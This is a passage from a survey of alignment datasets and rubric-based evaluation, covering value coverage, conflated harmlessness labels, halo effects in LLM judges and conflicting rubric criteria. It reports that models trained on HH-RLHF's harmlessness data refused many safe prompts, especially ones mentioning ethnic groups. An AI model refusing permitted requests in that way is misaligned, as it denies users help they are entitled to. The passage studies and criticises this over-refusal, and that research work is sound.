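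Relabelling old data can't show how people would have rated a dimension they were never asked about. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected new ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, and stereotypical bias, giving 27,375 ratings. Ali, Kocak and colleagues had argued in an earlier workshop paper on this project, *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, that datasets should cover more values than helpfulness and harmlessness.

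The 1,761 prompts and responses all concerned gender. The researchers generated the responses with a model that had no safety filtering so that participants would see a broad range of problems. All participants rated items from the same collection, with a German translation for those in Germany.

Different groups diverged on different dimensions:

- Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did.
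- Conservatives rated them as 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, which normally estimates changes in odds, so they are probably differences in odds rather than in average score. For example, if a woman has a 50% chance of rating a response above some point on the toxicity scale, a man whose odds are 18% lower has a chance of about 45%.

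Politics and ethnicity had no statistically significant effect on ratings of toxicity or helpfulness. A dataset with only these two dimensions would have given developers little reason to think that liberals and conservatives, or Black and White participants, judged the responses differently. This is the most direct evidence in any of these audits that a short list of dimensions can hide differences between groups. But the evidence covers only one topic in two countries, and a larger study might also find small differences in toxicity or helpfulness ratings.

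People within each group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, much lower than the 0.85 in the Value Imprint audit, so knowing that someone is conservative would be a poor substitute for asking for their own judgment.

### What models learned from each group

Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time. They kept the number of ratings equal within each comparison. GPT-4o-mini, which had agreed with human experts 85% of the time, scored the results.

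Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative participants' ratings. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper describes these as differences of about three to five percentage points.

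Conservative and Black participants had rated the responses higher for emotional awareness, so models trained on their ratings may have been held to a lower standard during training. But GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same standard. The experiment shows that training on different groups' ratings produces different behavior, but not that either group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

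The study also tested what happens when developers discard disagreement. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only items with unanimous ratings by 0.039. The researchers take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data may explain part of the result, since raters disagreed on about 85% of items and requiring unanimity leaves little to train on.

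### Choices that five attributes only partly explain

An audit can also test whether the recorded dimensions predict which response people choose. For *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built 8,298 test cases, each with a description of a fictional user, a question and two responses. Human evaluators picked the response that was more helpful and better suited to that user. The researchers then used a reward model to estimate each response's scores on the five HelpSteer2 attributes.

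All five attributes had little correlation with whether evaluators chose a response. Tao and colleagues conclude that personalisation involves something the attributes don't cover.

However, the same attributes predicted the winner within a pair fairly well. On questions written for a particular user, the response with the higher helpfulness score won 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess. The other four attributes predicted the winner 68% to 70% of the time.

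Both results can be true because the correlation pools responses to different questions. Suppose the two responses to one question score 1.0 and 1.2 for helpfulness, and the two responses to another score 3.0 and 3.2. If evaluators choose the higher-scoring response both times, helpfulness predicts every choice. But across all four responses, the correlation between score and choice is only 0.10, because most of the variation in scores is between questions.

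The accuracy figures are therefore more useful than the correlations. Accuracy fell as the choices became subtler, and on the hardest questions written for a particular user, each attribute predicted the winning response only 61% to 65% of the time. The attributes capture much of what makes a response suitable, but they miss more when both responses are already reasonably personal.

A fixed score for each response can't suit users who want different things. Models in the study were better at picking the suitable response when they could see the user's profile.

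This is still indirect evidence about values. The profiles cover things like occupation, diet and travel habits as well as personality, the evaluators judged on behalf of someone else, and a reward model supplied the attribute scores.

### Why a rubric can look sound with half its criteria missing

The audits so far compare a dataset with something outside it. A developer might hope to find omissions with less effort by checking the rubric itself. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* by randomly deleting half the criteria from 60 expert-written rubrics for office work and command-line computer tasks.

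They looked for the damage with 17 measures of quality. One used a panel of five experts, simulated by a language model, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. If n of N experts vote yes, the criterion scores

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

Unanimous approval gives 1. With five experts, four votes give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

Deleting an average of 7.3 criteria per rubric did not significantly change the panel's average score. The researchers describe the remaining criteria as individually healthy. But rewriting half the criteria so that a response could meet them with superficial features, such as keywords or length, greatly lowered the score.

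An average score across a rubric's criteria doesn't show whether any are missing. If ten criteria average 0.6 and someone deletes five at random, we should expect the remaining five to average about 0.6 too. Experts who examine the criteria one by one can object to a bad one, but they can't vote on one that was left out. Checks on the scores have the same limitation, since annotators can agree closely about accuracy and clarity whether or not the rubric has a dimension for faith.

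The deletion did lower two kinds of measures. One was the number of criteria, but this helps someone notice a gap only if they know how many there should be. The other was "representativeness", which fell modestly. To calculate it, simulated experts read the task instructions, list what a good answer should achieve, and rate how well the rubric covers each objective. This measure can reveal a gap because the objectives don't come from the rubric.

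Checking a rubric for missing criteria works best when the instructions state what matters. If a task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, an expert can see that a rubric ignores the subject line. But the grieving user in the earlier example may not mention religion. Aich and colleagues define a missing criterion as a requirement of the prompt that no criterion evaluates, so a value the user doesn't state may not count as missing.

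Real omissions may also be less random than those in the experiment. A developer who never considers religion will leave out every criterion about it, while random deletion usually leaves some related criteria behind. The gap should then be easier to find if the experts' list includes religion, and impossible to find if it doesn't.

### Disagreement without a missing value

Annotators who keep choosing different responses under the same rubric may care about something it omits, but their disagreement can also have other causes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as unclear tasks or the style of the response.

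If someone asks for "a summary" without giving a length, one annotator may expect a sentence and another a page. They can disagree about the responses even if they have the same values. A clearer prompt would resolve this disagreement, but adding a dimension for fairness or faith would not.

Some disagreement also comes only from how people use a scale. The 85% figure from Ali and colleagues counts any difference in ratings, even a single point. If three people all agree that a response is helpful, and each chooses 4 or 5 out of 5 with equal probability, their ratings will differ 75% of the time.

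*Diverging Preferences* argues against treating disagreement as random error. It also reports that standard reward models and LLM judges tend to favor one response decisively even when people are divided.

Style and values can also be hard to tell apart. An annotator who prefers the blunt response in the presentation example might like shorter answers or might value candour, and a researcher could reasonably classify both preferences as stylistic.

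### Each audit depends on its own list

Two of these audits examined HH-RLHF and gave very different impressions of it. Obi and colleagues found that 68% of the texts they labelled were mainly about information or knowledge. Liu and colleagues found that 86.5% of the pairs they took from the dataset differed on at least one of 66 values. Both figures can be correct, because the auditors used different lists of values and counted different things.

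The lists also have gaps. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their list draws mainly on Western sources and that other categories could lead to a different reading of the data. Its named sub-values omit faith, tradition and loyalty, although its description of well-being mentions a spiritual side. Liu and colleagues' list describes how a company wants its model to behave rather than what users value. Ali and colleagues chose five dimensions that suited responses about gender.

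None of these lists would properly capture the earlier example about dividing a bonus. Obi and colleagues put fairness, equality and equity in the same category, so an equal split and a split by hours worked would probably both count as justice. The 66 values include presenting several ethical perspectives fairly, which could favor a response that explains both options, but none of them addresses which division is fair. The other two sets of dimensions, from Ali and colleagues and HelpSteer2, do not cover the question.

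The audits handle the two consolations for a grieving user little better. Both would probably count as empathy in the first audit and score well for emotional awareness in Ali and colleagues' study. The closest of the 66 values calls for answering respectfully within religious frameworks, without endorsing them as literal truth or dismissing them. That could count against the response that says the mother is at peace with God, even if the user wants to hear it.

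A longer list of values would reveal more omissions. Liu and colleagues also worked with 266 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's real conversations, but that list reflects one assistant and its users. However long the list is, an auditor can report that a dataset lacks thrift only if thrift is on it. Researchers noticed the gap in IBM's questionnaire only after Bond and his Chinese colleagues wrote a survey that asked about what the questionnaire had left out.

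## When one score covers several values

A rubric can name a value without recording it separately. This can happen when one dimension is so broad that it covers several values, or when raters give each response almost the same score on separate dimensions. Someone can spot an overly broad dimension by reading the rubric carefully. Correlated scores are harder to interpret, because a response that is good in one way is often good in others too.

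### Three meanings of "harmless"

Harmlessness in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, is very broad. Suppose a user has taken a sleeping pill and asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol. One response swears at the user, warns that the combination can stop a person's breathing, and explains when to call an ambulance. The other politely declines to discuss drugs. An annotator who wants to prevent injury would call the refusal more harmful, while one who objects to swearing or thinks chatbots should refuse medical questions would call the warning more harmful. The dataset records only the choice, so it puts preventing injury, avoiding offence and refusing to answer under one label.

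In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined what the label covers in practice by using an algorithm to group the prompts that workers had written to provoke bad behaviour. The ten groups included racist language, theft, privacy, violence, drugs, harmful pranks, and prompts with no obvious connection to harm. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while another asked what someone eating alphabet soup would write. The data does not mark how serious each case is, so all of them carry equal weight.

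The researchers then read about 4,200 of the responses that counted as the harmless choice. Only 11.8% refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or printing a string of symbols. The other 43.7% were harmful, and the researchers concluded that workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse.

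The 43.7% may be too high, because the researchers did not challenge the workers' ideas of harm and counted a response as acceptable only if the model declined to go along with the prompt. A direct answer about alphabet soup could therefore have counted as harmful. Also, only one person labelled each response. But the 44.5% is clear evidence of conflation, because the dataset gives a considered refusal and a string of symbols the same label.

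Models trained on the data learned to refuse too often. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had little or no earlier safety training, so that any new caution would come from the dataset. Models trained only on the helpfulness half refused at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts and about 0.1% of safe ones. With the harmlessness half added, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so these figures may include some confused answers that weren't refusals.

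Refusal rates also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. The researchers took prompts about discrimination and changed only the group. One model refused 92% of the safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 30% of those about young people and 20% of those about older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the dataset, where the prompts are meant to provoke bad answers. A worker who rejected an insult to a minority may have wanted the model to treat that group with respect, but the model could instead learn to avoid talking about the group at all.

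Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They argue that many authors treat this trade-off as inevitable when some of it comes from oversimplified objectives and poor data. Refusing a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group doesn't protect anyone, so developers don't have to accept such refusals to make a model safe. The researchers recommend dealing with different harms separately, since preventing a leak of private data takes different expertise from reducing prejudice.

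Even a detailed definition can still combine several values in one score. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes a pass-or-fail safety rating in its annotation guidelines, alongside the five main attributes. A response fails if it contains hate speech, promotes illegal activity, or includes any curse word. These criteria are clear, but a response that swears while warning about a sleeping pill gets the same "fail" as one that incites violence.

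### What correctness adds to helpfulness

The five main attributes in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 have separate names and definitions, but some of their scores are closely related. The table shows each attribute's correlation with helpfulness and the squared correlation, which measures the variation they share.

| Attribute | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Shared variation, HelpSteer | Shared variation, HelpSteer2 |
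|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 73% | 89% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 40% | 25% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 6% | 3% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 7% | 0.4% |

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.943, so only about 11% of the variation in correctness is not explained by helpfulness. Someone who guessed each response's correctness from its helpfulness would typically be wrong by about 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4. Some of the unexplained variation is annotator error.

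The definitions explain part of the overlap. Annotators were to treat helpfulness as an overall quality rating. "Correctness" covered completeness as well as factual accuracy, and a response had to carry out the task fully to get the top score. A response that leaves out half of what the user asked for should therefore lose points on both.

A score's correlation with helpfulness also depends on how much the responses vary on that score. HelpSteer2 used stronger models, and its responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence. When nearly every response is coherent, coherence can't explain much of the difference between helpful and unhelpful ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that this left factual accuracy as the more important influence. The drop in coherence's correlation with helpfulness from 0.63 to 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that people had stopped caring about coherence.

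The original HelpSteer data shows how little extra information an attribute can add. Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together accounted for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7%. Coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, but it added almost nothing to the prediction once correctness was included.

The separate ratings were still useful for training. The team trained a model to write responses that matched requested scores on each attribute, then repeated the training without one attribute at a time. On MT Bench, a test of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded out of 10, the full version scored 7.54. The score fell to between 6.92 and 7.17 whichever attribute was left out, although the differences and the test were both small. Removing helpfulness slightly raised the score on a truthfulness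 test, from 0.561 to 0.575, which suggests that the two goals sometimes conflict.

An average correlation can hide conflicts between values. For example, false answers that reassure users may be too rare in the dataset to affect the correlation much, but they are the kind of answer for which developers most need separate scores.

### Five criteria that move together

LLM judges can also blur dimensions. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests in which an LLM judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. The researchers had four judges score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict.

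Their first diagnostic, schematic adherence, measures how well the five scores predict the verdict. It fits the equation

verdict = β₀ + β₁(correctness) + β₂(completeness) + β₃(safety) + β₄(conciseness) + β₅(style) + error

where each β is a weight estimated from the data. A second version adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. The result is the share of variation in the verdicts that the better version explains.

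| Judge | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

The second diagnostic, psychometric validity, checks whether the criteria behave like separate measures. It relies partly on factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why many scores rise and fall together. For example, pupils who do well in algebra may also do well in geometry, and those who do well in French may also do well in Spanish. A factor analysis of their marks might then yield two factors, roughly mathematics and languages.

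Discriminant validity means that measures of different things can be told apart. If French and algebra marks had a correlation of 0.93, we might suspect that both exams mainly tested something else, such as reading speed. Feuer and colleagues combine checks of discriminant validity with a measure of internal consistency, which shows whether a criterion's scores agree across questions. They also lower the result when a judge often fails to give a usable score.

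Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged across the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that supposedly distinct criteria are almost interchangeable. Conciseness was more distinct from the others, but it had little influence on the verdict.

The verdict results need careful interpretation because the instructions told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each task. An equation with fixed weights wouldn't fit the verdicts of a judge that followed these instructions. Suppose a judge uses only correctness for half the questions and only style for the other half. If the correctness and style scores are unrelated, fixed weights can explain only 50% of the variation in its verdicts.

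But changing weights matters much less when the criteria are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.93 between the two scores, fixed weights would explain about 97% of the variation. If DeepSeek's criteria were as closely related as the average suggests, changing weights can't account for most of its unexplained variation. The rest would have to come from noise or from something outside the five scores. Some noise came from the software, which could not extract about 13.5% of DeepSeek's scores in the setting with the worst result and recorded them as "no preference".

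The high correlations also have innocent explanations. The models compared ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, and any competent judge would find GPT-4 more correct, more complete and better written. The rubric also links some criteria. It includes following instructions about style in its definition of correctness, and it says that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A judge who followed these definitions closely could still give correlated scores.

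### Halo effects and good responses

An annotator who likes a warm, fluent response may overlook its factual errors because of the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences separate scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research since 1920 on this effect in human ratings as a reason to have LLM judges assess criteria separately, as Rao and Callison-Burch do. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbot answers often confused the criteria, and that some gave more credit for length and apparent effort than for accuracy.

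However, high correlations could mean that good responses are good in several ways. A model that misunderstands a question will probably give an answer that is incorrect, incomplete and unhelpful. A rater who gives it low scores for all three has described it accurately.

One error can lower the scores on several criteria, even carefully separated ones. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had an experienced consultant revise their rubric so that its criteria would not overlap. The final five include data integrity, analytical rigour and execution precision. A wrong calculation could still produce a false figure, break a chain of reasoning and count as a failed operation, so it could fairly lower all three scores.

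The HelpSteer2 figures suggest that raters contribute to the overlap between helpfulness and correctness. After filtering, agreement between annotators was about 0.79 for both attributes. Treat these figures as estimates of reliability, and suppose that annotators' errors on one attribute were unrelated to their errors on the other. Even if the two attributes were identical, their correlation would then be at most about 0.79 for single ratings, or about 0.92 for averages of three. The actual correlation is 0.943, so annotators who rate a response too highly for helpfulness probably tend to rate it too highly for correctness as well.

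A halo effect would produce these shared errors, but so would overlooking a mistake. An annotator who doesn't notice a wrong date will overrate the answer's correctness, and may reasonably overrate its helpfulness for the same reason.

### Estimating residual halo

Researchers can separate halo from real quality by first estimating how good each response is, then looking for patterns in what that estimate leaves unexplained. Sunkavalli (2026) did this with student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit with hypotheses and main analyses fixed before data collection. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English.

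A statistical model predicted each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Suppose the model expects a judge to give an essay 120 out of 200 on each of the five competencies, but the judge gives it 160 on all of them. Every residual is then +40. The estimate of residual halo is the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies across many essays, which is higher when the residuals rise and fall together like this.

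On the Portuguese essays, the twelve judges had an average residual halo of 0.264. The figure for trained human raters, who had scored two sets of English essays, was 0.148. The gap of 0.116 barely exceeded the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges and the human raters scored different essays in different languages, using different criteria.

Sunkavalli then had eleven judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together. The result reversed:

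| Essay set | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The same human scores gave residual halo between 0.00 and 0.26 when analysed on their own, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when analysed with the judges' scores. The difference came from calibration, the step that estimates essay quality and rater severity from the available scores.

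For example, suppose two human raters each give an essay 4 on every trait. If the analysis includes only their scores, the essay's estimated quality is about 4 and the residuals are close to zero. If the analysis also includes eleven LLM judges who rate this essay lower, even after adjusting for their usual severity, the estimate falls to about 3 and both humans have residuals of about +1 on every trait. The humans then appear to show halo, although they may just have liked the essay more than the judges did.

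Residual halo therefore depends on whose opinion sets the standard. Annotators who valued an essay for reasons the majority didn't share could look biased in the same way. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether LLM judges show more halo than people, and notes that the second comparison was added only after the first result was known.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to change one quality of a text and check whether the scores for other qualities move. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 such changes. For example, adding spelling mistakes to a summary should lower its scores for grammar and for fluency, which they define to include grammar, but not its score for informativeness. They applied the changes to 1,000 texts and found that even GPT-4 confused different criteria. GPT-4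 is now an old model, but the same test would work on newer judges and on people.

It also helps to compare people and LLM judges on the same responses, because differences between their scores then can't come from the responses. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared scores for the clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness of health answers in three Indian languages. They counted how many independent directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation in the scores. All four were needed for the human scores, but three or fewer were enough for 11 of the 14 judges. This suggests that some of the overlap between the scores comes from the judges. But random human error could also add directions, so the gap doesn't prove that people made finer distinctions.

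Requesting each score separately has mixed results. Sunkavalli found that having six cheaper judges score each competency in a separate request cut their median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16. In Arena-Hard Auto, Feuer and colleagues found that judging criteria separately changed the scores dramatically but largely preserved the ranking of models. Both explanations may therefore be partly right, with judges carrying an impression from one criterion to the next and the strongest models also being better on most criteria.

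High internal consistency can't show what the judge contributes to the scores. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built science answers for which the correct verdict on every checklist item was known. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts had an internal consistency of 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. To work out the judge's contribution, a developer needs answers with known correct verdicts or deliberate changes to the judge's instructions.

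For human preference data, a developer could have one group of annotators rate only correctness and another rate only helpfulness. If the two sets of scores still correlated as strongly as their reliability allowed, the overlap would mostly come from the responses or the definitions. A much lower correlation would suggest that the overlap came from the raters. HelpSteer2 can't be used for this test because its annotators rated every attribute.

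Even a perfectly measured correlation between two qualities describes how they vary together across responses, not how people weigh them against each other. One user might accept a small factual error to get advice that fits their situation, while another never would. This difference would show up only if both users had to choose between a more accurate response and one that better fits their situation.

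## When criteria conflict and the rubric gives no weights

Even if a rubric covers every relevant value and raters score each criterion perfectly, one response can score higher on some criteria and lower on others. Someone then has to decide which criteria matter more. Many rubrics give no weights, but the data still lists one response as better overall.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks how to get to campus. Response A suggests walking or taking the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends one option.

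| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Result | | | A wins, 0.70 to 0.30 | B wins, 0.70 to 0.30 |

The rubric allows both sets of weights and any in between, so two people could accept all four criteria, agree on every pass and fail, and still choose different winners.

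### Permitted weights and supported verdicts

To work out when a rubric does determine a winner, give each criterion k a value x_k, which is +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they do equally well. The weights w_k add up to 1, and A's lead is the sum of w_k · x_k. The permitted weights, W, are all the sets of weights that the rubric allows. A's lead then lies in the interval

[lowest Σ w_k x_k over W, highest Σ w_k x_k over W]

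The rubric supports a verdict for A only if A's lowest possible lead is above zero, and a verdict for B only if A's highest possible lead is below zero. In the travel example, if the first two criteria have a combined weight of s, A's lead is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. Since s can be anything from 0.30 to 0.70, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither verdict. If the rubric also required the first two criteria to make up at least 60% of the total weight, A's lead would range from +0.20 to +0.40, and A would win under every permitted weighting.

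If a rubric specifies only that every criterion counts for something, it supports a verdict only when one response dominates the other, meaning it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When each response is better on at least one criterion, the criteria conflict, and naming a winner requires an extra premise about what matters more. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a judge names a winner without stating that premise. The term describes the judge's output, not its internal reasoning.

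People also resolve conflicts between criteria differently. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, two crowdworkers and two domain experts judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs in their sample on which the criteria conflicted but all four raters agreed which response was better on each criterion. Raters still chose opposite overall winners on seven of these pairs. On four of the seven, raters who disagreed overall had given identical criterion ratings, including how strong each preference was, so no formula that uses only those ratings could reproduce both choices. MultiPref's official labels settle such disagreements by majority vote, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

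Conflicts are fairly common in safety data. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles. In 15% to 20% of pairs from HH-RLHF's harmlessness half and PKU-SafeRLHF, at least two principles favoured different responses. When principles conflicted, the HH-RLHF annotators most often sided with those against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often with those for helpfulness, obedience and free speech. This order is unsurprising because their task was to identify harm, but nobody had written it down. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) draws on this work to argue that the principles people write down can differ greatly from those they enforce.

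The order also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle. When the principles agreed, annotators went against them 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF, so either the annotators or GPT-4o made many judgments that the principles don't explain.

### TradeoffBench

Pan and colleagues built the benchmark TradeoffBench to test whether LLM judges recognise when a rubric doesn't determine which response is better. It uses simple tasks, such as saying whether 66 or 11 is larger, and five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. In one pair, both responses correctly answer 66, but one is too long and the other leaves out a required fact.

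In the main test, the judges didn't need to read the responses because they received the exact result for each criterion. They were told to name a winner only when one response dominated the other, and to answer "underdetermined" when the criteria conflicted. The instructions explicitly banned weights, priorities and majority voting. Six open-weight models, with reasoning turned off or unavailable, judged 4,200 pairs. All six judged all 2,566 dominance cases and all 289 equal pairs correctly. On the 1,345 conflicts, they named unsupported winners 9% to 81% of the time.

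The researchers then swapped the two responses and ran the test again:

| Judge | Named a winner in the original order | Chose the same response in both orders | Chose the first position in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.9% | 0 pairs | 0 pairs |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 10.4% | 102 pairs | 0 pairs |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 17.6% | 62 pairs | 11 pairs |
| Phi-4-14B | 22.4% | 165 pairs | 0 pairs |
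| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 72 pairs | 78 pairs |
| GLM-4-9B | 81.1% | 176 pairs | 766 pairs |

Many of the unsupported verdicts therefore depended on the order of the responses. GLM-4-9B, the worst performer, chose whichever response came first in more than half the conflicts. But across the six judges, a judge chose the same response in both orders 577 times, and all 577 choices followed the banned majority rule. For example, if A won on three criteria and B on two, the judge chose A.

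Majority voting gives every criterion equal weight, which is a judgment about what matters. It also gives influence to whoever decides how to divide the rubric into criteria. If an author writes three criteria about accuracy and one about warmth, a more accurate response can beat a warmer one by three votes to one. If the author combines the accuracy criteria into one, the result is a tie, even though everyone values warmth as much as before.

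Reasoning almost eliminated the violations. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning turned on, using every possible combination of results on five criteria. The models broke the rule in only two of 9,720 judgments where criteria conflicted, and got all the dominance and equality cases right. In one of the two failures, the model identified the four-to-one split but still chose the majority side.

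Even a model that can follow a rule for conflicting criteria needs the instructions to state it. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged 200 conflicting pairs from their full text, in both orders. With the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 judgments. When the instructions left the trade-off open and asked for an overall assessment, it named a winner in 176 of 400. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all 400), its answer did not state a premise that would justify the choice, and 52 of the 119 answers contained only the criterion results and a verdict.

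These choices also followed the majority. GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 5% of conflicts that split one to one, 66% of those that split two to one, and 96% of those that split four to one. The instructions allowed it to name a winner, but a model trained on these verdicts would be trained on a majority rule that the rubric's author never chose. Because the tasks are artificial, the 29.8% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

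Even when the dominance rule is stated, priorities can enter through the criterion scores. On the 23 MultiPref conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol had to score the criteria itself and then apply the rule. It named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments because its scores showed one response dominating where all four human raters had seen a conflict. All 16 verdicts were consistent with its own scores, so checking them against those scores would find no error.

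### MultiPref and the choice of rater

Pan and colleagues then removed the LLM judge to test how much it matters whose criterion scores the dominance rule uses. For 80 MultiPref raters, they compared the rule's result with each rater's overall preference, once using the rater's own criterion scores and once using the average scores of the other three people who judged the pair.

In 2,707 judgments, the rater had a clear overall preference, and both the rater's own scores and the peers' average scores produced a winner. The rater's own scores led to the wrong winner 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% for the peers' average. A single peer's scores did about as badly in a separate comparison (29.9%, against 0.6% for the rater's own), so averaging did not cause the gap.

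In all these cases, the scores produced a winner without any trade-off, so better weights could not have helped. If a developer averages several people's scores for truthfulness and helpfulness, a response may win under the rubric even though a particular rater rejected it.

The 0.6% probably makes the criteria look better than they are. The same person gave the criterion scores and the overall verdict, so a halo effect may have made them agree more. Some of the 28.8% must come from carelessness or missed errors rather than different values. But the size of the gap is good evidence that one person's criterion scores can't safely replace another's.

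The researchers also tried to infer each rater's priorities from up to four earlier choices between responses with conflicting scores. If a rater chose the more truthful response over the more helpful one, for instance, the researchers ruled out any weights that would have favoured the more helpful one. For two of the 80 raters, no fixed weights fitted all their choices. The inferred weights determined a winner in another 110 comparisons. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the result was wrong in 16 (15%). A few choices therefore give some evidence of a person's priorities, but not enough to rely on when the criteria conflict.

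### HUMAINE and partly declared priorities

A rubric's author can narrow the permitted weights without fixing them exactly. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) with 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant sent the same messages to two anonymous models, compared them on four criteria, and chose an overall winner. The criteria, which came from a pilot study, were task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and "trust, ethics and safety".

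The dominance rule settled 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Pan and colleagues then required each criterion to have between 20% and 40% of the total weight. With these limits, a response that wins on three of the four criteria always beats one that wins on the fourth. If the fourth criterion has weight w, the lead is 1 − 2w, which is at least 0.20 because w is at most 0.40. A response that wins on two criteria, loses on one and ties on the last gets no verdict, because its lead could be 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.

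The new limits settled another 756 comparisons, raising the share settled by 2.5 percentage points. When the participant had a clear overall preference, the verdict contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% under dominance, which needs no declared premise. The premise was therefore right about most people, but relying on it led to more errors.

The researchers also tried limits that let safety have up to 55% of the weight. If safety is the only criterion against a response, that response's lead can fall to 1 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.10, so the rule gives no verdict. This happened in 238 of the 756 comparisons. Their results imply that 225 of the 238 participants had a clear overall preference, and that 14 of them (6%) preferred the response that won only on safety. When a response won only on one of the other three criteria, 14 of 498 participants (3%) preferred it.

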